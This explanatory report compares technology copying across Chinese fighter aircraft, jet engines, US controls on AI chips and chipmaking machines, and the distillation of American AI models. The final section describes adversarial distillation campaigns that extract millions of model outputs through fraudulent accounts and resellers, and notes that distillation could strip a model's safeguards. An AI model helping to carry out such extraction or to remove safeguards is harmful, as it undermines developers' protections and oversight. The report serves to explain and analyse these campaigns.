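The Gillis apply the theory to two cases. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose all-big-gun armament made older ones obsolete. Germany commissioned its first equivalent, the Nassau, in 1909 and went on to challenge British superiority at sea. German shipyards and steelmakers could adapt quickly to the new design. China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters when the Gillis wrote, even though it had far easier access to foreign technology than Germany had and could steal data through computer networks. In 2016 a Chinese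 businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to taking part in a hacking conspiracy whose targets included data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters.

### China's aircraft and the falling lag

The comparison with Germany has a serious weakness. By 1906 Germany was already making more steel than Britain and had a strong shipbuilding industry. China began to modernise its air force in the 1990s with an aircraft industry that was decades out of date. China's longer lag could therefore be due as much to its weaker industry as to the greater complexity of the product. Access to samples also differed, since Tupolev had three complete B-29s and China never had an F-22.

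A better test is to compare China with itself. Each lag is the time between the leader's entry into service and the follower's, and the J-10 dates are approximate.

| Leader's aircraft | Chinese counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, 1979 | J-10, about 2005 | About 26 years |
| F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | About 12 years |

The lag fell by more than half even though the F-22 is much more complex than the F-16, which suggests that complexity was not the main influence. The J-20 may be less stealthy than the F-22, which would make the true lag longer, but it is hard to dispute that the lag shrank. The Gillis could reply that Chinese industry improved even faster than aircraft became more complex. That is probably true, and it means their theory can still explain why copying is hard, but is a poor basis for predicting that China will stay behind.

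The United States stopped building F-22s in 2011 after delivering fewer than 200, and by 2025 most outside estimates put China's J-20 fleet at 300 or more. But the United States has also built over a thousand F-35s. In September 2025 China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier with an electromagnetic catapult. Two new tailless aircraft had appeared over Chinese cities in December 2024, and neither looked like a copy of anything American. Those two are only prototypes, and observers at Tushino in 1947 learned that a few aircraft in flight reveal little about what a factory can produce.

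### Chinese jet engines

The engines fit the Gillis' theory much better. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that is the probability for each flight, a fleet would lose an average of one aircraft every thousand flights. If each fighter had two engines that failed independently, both would fail on only one flight in a million.

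China had little trouble with airframes. It built the Russian Su-27 under licence in the 1990s and then produced its own version without a licence. It developed the J-15, a carrier fighter, with the help of an unfinished Soviet prototype bought from Ukraine. But these aircraft and the first J-10s and J-20s flew with Russian engines for years, because the Chinese WS-10 was unreliable. The Gillis cite the J-15's engine as an example of the problem.

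The Soviets had their copy of the Nene in squadron service within about three years. China received its first Su-27s in 1992, and with them Russian AL-31 engines of the class it wanted to build. Its own WS-10 reached squadrons only around 2010, about 18 years later, or six times as long as the Soviets had needed, and took several more years to become dependable. The comparison is imperfect because the WS-10 was not a straightforward copy of the AL-31, but both countries had plenty of intact engines to cut up. Modern turbine blades are often single crystals of metal with tiny cooling channels inside, and measuring one is much easier than growing thousands of them without defects.

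China did eventually build usable engines for its advanced fighters. By the early 2020s it was fitting versions of the WS-10 to new J-20s and even to the single-engined J-10C, which suggests it no longer expected frequent failures. Newer J-15s also have Chinese engines. By 2023 the J-20 was flying with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine intended for it from the start. The F-22 had entered service with an engine of that class in 2005. China does not publish failure rates or the number of hours its engines last between overhauls, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap in durability remains.

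An air force may not need to close that gap. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese-built J-10Cs against India, and American officials told Reuters that one of them had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. One battle can't show that China has caught up with the West and even overtaken it, as The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* suggests, because the result also depended on missiles, radar, pilots and tactics, and the J-10C is not a stealth fighter. But the J-10C did its job with an engine that may well wear out sooner than an American one. Replacing engines more often makes an air force more expensive to run, but a country that can afford it may accept that.

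## Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. China can field a fighter whose engine wears out early, but slow AI chips are harder to make up for, because developers buy chips by the hundred thousand and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, releases a much faster generation about every two years.

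### Why compute became the target

Developers train an AI model by having it make predictions repeatedly and adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Each use of the finished model then requires a smaller calculation. Both training and use need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

Chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Researchers publish many of their methods, much of the training data comes from the public internet, and engineers change jobs. Chips are physical goods, and very few companies can make the best ones. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips and relies on lithography machines from a single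 Dutch company, ASML.

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre (nm) light and sharpen it with a layer of water, so they are called immersion machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm.

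Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. A factory without EUV can still make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, 2026).

### The rules from 2019 to January 2026

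The restrictions on EUV came first. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has legally entered China since.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left the arithmetic almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had very fast memory but about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. This made it poor for training models but good for running them.

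ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20 chips by April 2025. It also estimates that about 86% of the AI compute China has legally bought from foreign companies since 2020 arrived after the first controls. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA recalls that speed limits caused similar trouble in the 1990s, when buyers got around them by combining several slower chips.

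In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip sales worldwide and the parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. The government required licences for the H20 in April and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. BIS set the terms in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume that goes to American users and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access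 to the chips. ChinaTalk still described the H200 orders as in regulatory limbo that spring.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing it, and the controls on physical shipments generally allowed this. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) released a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls this way.

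Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model.

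The rule took effect on 19 November, but some of its provisions allow more time.

| Provision | Timing |
|---|---|
| Licences to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers | From 19 November 2026 |
| Repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule | From 19 November 2026 |
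| Shipments already on their way | Conditional exemption for 30 days |
| Data centres that were already serving such companies | 90 days to obtain a licence, until about 17 February 2027 |
| Public comments, which could lead to changes | Until 19 January 2027 |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as a grace period for pending chip sales. But Morrison Foerster cites the clause itself, which covers only existing data-centre services, so a company with a new sale may not get the extra time.

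An operator could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its Chinese customers among several sites, so the rule adds together data centres that are linked to share their work. Unlinked sites could still avoid it. The rule also depends on suppliers finding out who their customers' customers are, which can take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

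### How much compute China obtained

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 how much compute China could use and where that compute came from. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
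| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's AI compute. If the table is roughly right, the November rule targets China's largest source, rented chips, although that figure is also the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This delay should matter little when a whole run stays inside one foreign data centre, but splitting a run among many small sites would be much harder.

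Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, leaving out rented chips. Epoch AI reached the figure by two routes:

1. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these came from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It then adjusted the total for allegations that might be false or overstated, and for smuggling that nobody had noticed.
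2. It multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips that each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did their own smuggling.

The first method gave a central estimate of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Most of the uncertainty in the first comes from the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI put at about 25% but thought could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

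The agreement among published estimates is less impressive than it seems, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's second method both built on work by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

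Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI. That is a somewhat higher markup than East Germany paid for embargoed goods. Buyers also don't get Nvidia's repair service, which matters when thousands of chips have to run together for weeks.

Export controls cannot take back equipment that a rival has already bought. The A800s, H800s and H20s in China kept working after each ban, as did the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

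### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei, the electronics company that leads China's chip effort, makes the Ascend series of AI chips. Its Ascend 950PR of 2026 is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 of 2022, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. By that measure, Huawei is more than four years behind, or about two generations of Nvidia chips. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

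The gap in quantity is even larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Feith cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of all American production for 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

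These comparisons use the makers' stated speeds. ChinaTalk notes that nobody outside China has properly tested whether Huawei's chips reach those speeds. The real gap may be wider, as it was with the Soviet copies of Texas Instruments chips.

### Copying the EUV machine

An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and costs around $250 million. Inside it, lasers strike molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off the ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs light of this wavelength, so the machine directs it with mirrors, which take the German company Zeiss months to make. The machine has more than 100,000 components, about as many as the B-29 had.

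A laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

Tupolev had three complete bombers to copy, while the Shenzhen team probably had no complete EUV machine. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly worried in 2026 that one had reached China, but ASML categorically denied shipping any there. Liu (2026) explains in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that a secret delivery would be hard because the machine weighs 180 tonnes and needs long installation and regular servicing. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others secondhand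 through intermediaries, and used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

The project also recruited recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers who had worked on the original machine, and gave them false names. Signing bonuses in China's wider recruitment drive started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. That fits the Bucy Report's emphasis on teaching, though the report was mostly concerned with sellers who taught willingly.

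About 100 recent graduates took apart components from EUV and DUV machines and tried to reassemble them, earning a bonus if they succeeded. A camera filmed each desk, presumably recording the order of the steps, which a finished part does not show.

The team still lacked mirrors as good as Zeiss's. A state optics institute in Changchun had brought the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics needed much more work.

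### The Chinese machines in late 2026

The EUV prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Richard Yu publicly confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography. The same month, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. The light source produced 15 watts, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, while ASML's production machines use hundreds.

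Such announcements are weak evidence of progress towards a working factory. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, said that China might be publicising its prototypes to persuade Washington that the controls were pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn added that a South Korean company had also printed a pattern with its own EUV source, which meant little for commercial production.

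The Chinese government wanted working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters contrasted these dates with analysts' forecasts that it would take a decade, but making a few working chips is a different milestone from commercial production. ASML, for example, shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial production with EUV did not begin until 2019.

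ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. At the 70% average from Mansfield's study, a copier would need about 13 years. Counting from early 2025, China would reach commercial production in roughly 2038. Mansfield's ratios varied so widely that 2032 or 2043 would not be surprising, and the embargo could push the date later.

Low and colleagues, who analysed ASML's record in more detail, also suggest the late 2030s. Analysts at the bank UBS do not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who estimated in November that China is 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips because it lacks EUV. ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024,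 which would mean that China had not narrowed the gap in two years, though the company has an interest in reassuring shareholders about competition.

China is much closer with immersion DUV. It began limited production of its own machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Financial Times found that the leading Chinese model used lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Optics therefore remain a bottleneck for Chinese industry in both kinds of machine.

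### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls say they slow Chinese AI, and critics say they speed up Chinese self-reliance. Some of the best evidence for the supporters' view comes from Reuters' sources inside the Chinese effort, who said that the restrictions had slowed progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Chinese companies also paid smugglers' prices and rented chips abroad, which suggests that they could not get enough at home. Chinese developers reportedly delayed new models in November 2026, which would also support this view if a chip shortage was the cause.

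Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This is weaker evidence, because heavy American spending on data centres would probably have reduced China's share anyway. Slower access to compute also does not necessarily slow model development in proportion, since developers can save some compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

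The critics can point to Nvidia's loss of market share in China. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies had made about half of the AI compute located in the country by early 2026, compared with at most a tenth before the controls. China started its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, the year Washington restricted sales to Huawei and the Netherlands blocked the EUV sale. Self-sufficiency in chips was already a Chinese goal, but the controls gave private companies a reason to share it. Another Chinese report, 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), cites Fouquet as saying that ASML held nearly 100% of its market in China for almost 30 years. Chinese toolmakers had little hope of winning customers while those customers could buy from ASML.

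Lewis argues this has happened repeatedly. When the United States restricted satellite exports, European companies developed their own components and China improved its rockets. Turkey built a successful drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. Lewis concedes that controls can make a rival's products worse and more expensive, but thinks this has not been worth the damage to American industry.

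These precedents fit some parts of chipmaking better than others. Several countries could already build satellite parts or drones, so a buyer who was refused could buy elsewhere or learn from existing examples. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and China had yet to produce a usable substitute after several years of exceptional effort.

Both sides may be right, because a country can become more self-reliant and have less compute at the same time. Huawei has gained a market that Nvidia would otherwise have kept, but supplies it with fewer and slower chips than Nvidia would have.

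Loosening the controls may not undo China's push for self-reliance. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Chinese companies also kept developing immersion DUV machines while ASML was still selling them some. The rules have changed so often that Chinese buyers have good reason to want a domestic supplier even when they can buy abroad. Fouquet argues that selling China older equipment keeps it dependent, and the DUV machines ASML sells there use a design from 2015. But ASML has a stake in this argument, since it expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

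In late November 2026 the US Congress was considering whether to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including the older DUV machines. The Dutch government was trying to stop it. How long the act would delay China depends on how soon China can make immersion machines in quantity. UBS expects this in two to five years, in which case the act would cause a fairly brief shortage and give Chinese toolmakers a captive market. Low and colleagues expect large-scale use of Chinese machines good enough for 7 nm chips only in the mid-2030s, which would make the act much more valuable.

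## Training AI models on the outputs of other models, 2023–2026

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from asking an American AI model questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers openly use this technique, called distillation, on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute between Washington and Beijing is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

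Most of the accusations concern Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and the GPT models made by OpenAI, which also runs ChatGPT. Both companies keep their models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers get little besides the text the models produce.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student.

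A developer who has the teacher's full probabilities can train the student to match them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. They worked with images and speech, but the same formula applies to tokens. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower a number called the loss:

Loss = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The sum covers every possible token, and the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

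Much of the information is in the small probabilities. A model that recognises pictures may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. To make such small numbers count, Hinton and his co-authors flattened the probabilities of both models with a setting called temperature, *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

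The *z* values are the model's raw scores. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary probabilities. At *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. A higher temperature also weakens the effect of this loss on the parameters, so they multiplied the loss by *T*² when combining it with ordinary training on the correct answers.

In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network misread 67 handwritten digits in a standard test. A smaller network misread 146 when trained in the normal way, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After one adjustment for how rarely it predicted 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 for images of other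 digits.

### Copying from text alone

Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its probabilities, its design and its training data, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, pointed out. The copier then has only the teacher's written answers and can train the student to make those answers as likely as possible:

Loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

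Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability that the student produces that token after reading everything before it. Kim and Rush introduced this approach for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They used a large model to translate a set of sentences and trained a smaller model on the translations. This raised the English-to-German score by up to 4 points on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, according to *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

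An invented example shows what the text leaves out. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the teacher answers "Canberra".

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Loss, using the full probabilities | | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Loss, using only the teacher's text | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

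Both students have the same loss when measured against the text alone, but comparing the full probabilities shows that student B is further from the teacher, because it ranks Melbourne far above Sydney. A copier could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, but a word with a probability of 1% would appear only about once in a hundred answers. An engineer has a similar problem when trying to work out tolerances by measuring a captured part.

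Neither method yields the teacher's parameters. Very different sets of parameters can produce the same outputs, and the student may differ from the teacher in size and design. The Ryad designers similarly reproduced the behaviour of IBM's computers with their own circuits. The teacher's outputs also do not show which documents it was trained on, which training methods its developers tried and abandoned, or how they kept thousands of chips working together.

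Someone copying a model can learn more from it than from an aircraft or a chip, because they can ask it for help, try out the answer and come back with another question. Buyers kept learning in a similar way through the channels that the Bucy Report ranked highest. However, a model can demonstrate only its skills, not how its developers produced them.

### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Early imitations of ChatGPT seemed more capable than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and their co-authors trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which they could collect without sending requests to OpenAI. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.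 They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which hid their mistakes from raters who did not check the facts.

Copying a narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 generated examples of one type of factual question, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT's abilities in general would take an enormous and varied dataset, and that developers would gain more from a stronger base model, the general model they then train for particular skills.

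The Chinese company DeepSeek published stronger results in January 2025. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* introduced R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek also trained two versions of a much smaller base model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other trained on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table gives the percentage of questions each model, including R1, answered correctly.

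| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test and took far less computing power to train, not counting what DeepSeek had already used to train R1. It closed 78% of the gap between that model and R1 on the AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 43% on science questions. Similarly, the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME by 28.9% to 9.3% but trailed it on the science test by 33.8% to 49.9%. Ways of working through a problem seem to transfer better than knowledge, perhaps because a small model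 can store fewer facts.

These results probably overstate what an outsider can get from an American model. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could use its full reasoning. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), companies usually obscure their models' full reasoning from users, which is why copiers try so hard to extract it. The student models also scored below R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek's researchers called distillation economical and effective but thought going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

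### Anthropic's accusations

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), three Chinese companies had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic named a fourth company, Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the figures.

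| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |

Anthropic dated the Alibaba exchanges to the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June 2026, an average of about 640,000 a day. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which mixed their requests with those of other customers.

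The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. One exchange may be a single step in a long programming task. DeepSeek's total was the smallest, but it included requests for Claude to grade answers, and grades can guide a student model's reinforcement learning without giving it text to imitate. In DeepSeek's own experiment, just 800,000 samples were enough to greatly improve a smaller model.

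Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls on chips, so it had reasons to make the campaigns look large. But it said specifically that it had matched technical records of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of the MiniMax campaign fit that company's published product plans. Outsiders cannot check the counts because only Anthropic and its partners have the logs.

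Copiers can get access to a publicly sold AI model almost immediately, so the only delay left is the time needed to copy it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The Soviet Union, by contrast, waited eight weeks for its first B-29 and about two years for pieces of a Sidewinder.

### The September advisory and its dates

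The US government also made this accusation in April 2026. In a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that it could remove a model's safeguards.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), Z.AI had allegedly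 extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve models came out later. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the agencies' own end date of mid-2025.

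The agencies may have been using "R1" and "V3" to refer to whole families of models. DeepSeek released a revised R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 throughout the year, and it could have trained these on the outputs of some of the listed models. This would make the accusation more plausible, but the problem with the end date would remain. The later American models on the list came out too late to have been used in training the original R1, which persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up. Only the listed GPT-4 models were available early enough, and the advisory does not separate their contribution from that of the others.

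The list for Moonshot has a different weakness. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. OpenAI lets anyone download its trained parameters, so Moonshot did not need to deceive anyone to use it.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. That data may have been cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4's output, so ten billion tokens would have cost about $150,000. If DeepSeek saved a lot of money through distillation, it did so mainly by not having to repeat research that American companies had paid for.

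### Chinese documents and replies

Chinese publications provide evidence of distillation that is independent of American competitors' claims. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

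In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. They cautioned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Something similar happened in East Germany, where patent filings fell in the industries that received the most stolen information. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using US models in much the same way.

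The documents show that the practice is common, but they contain less evidence about China's leading models. The published examples involve fairly small datasets and specific skills. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan were still using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A company distilling a competitor's newest model on a large scale would probably not publish a paper about it.

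American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The Chinese government encourages companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell them in its documents to distil American models. In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

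In its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added any such material at that stage. Because people post chatbot answers online, some distillation now happens by accident, and developers cannot prevent it by screening their customers.

### How much of China's progress came from distillation

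A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing does not fit Washington's view very well. SCSP traces the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before late 2024, when the agencies say the first campaign began. The gap grew in 2025 while more Chinese companies allegedly joined in. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, or the gap might have grown even more without distillation. SCSP cautions that test scores cannot separate home-grown progress from copying.

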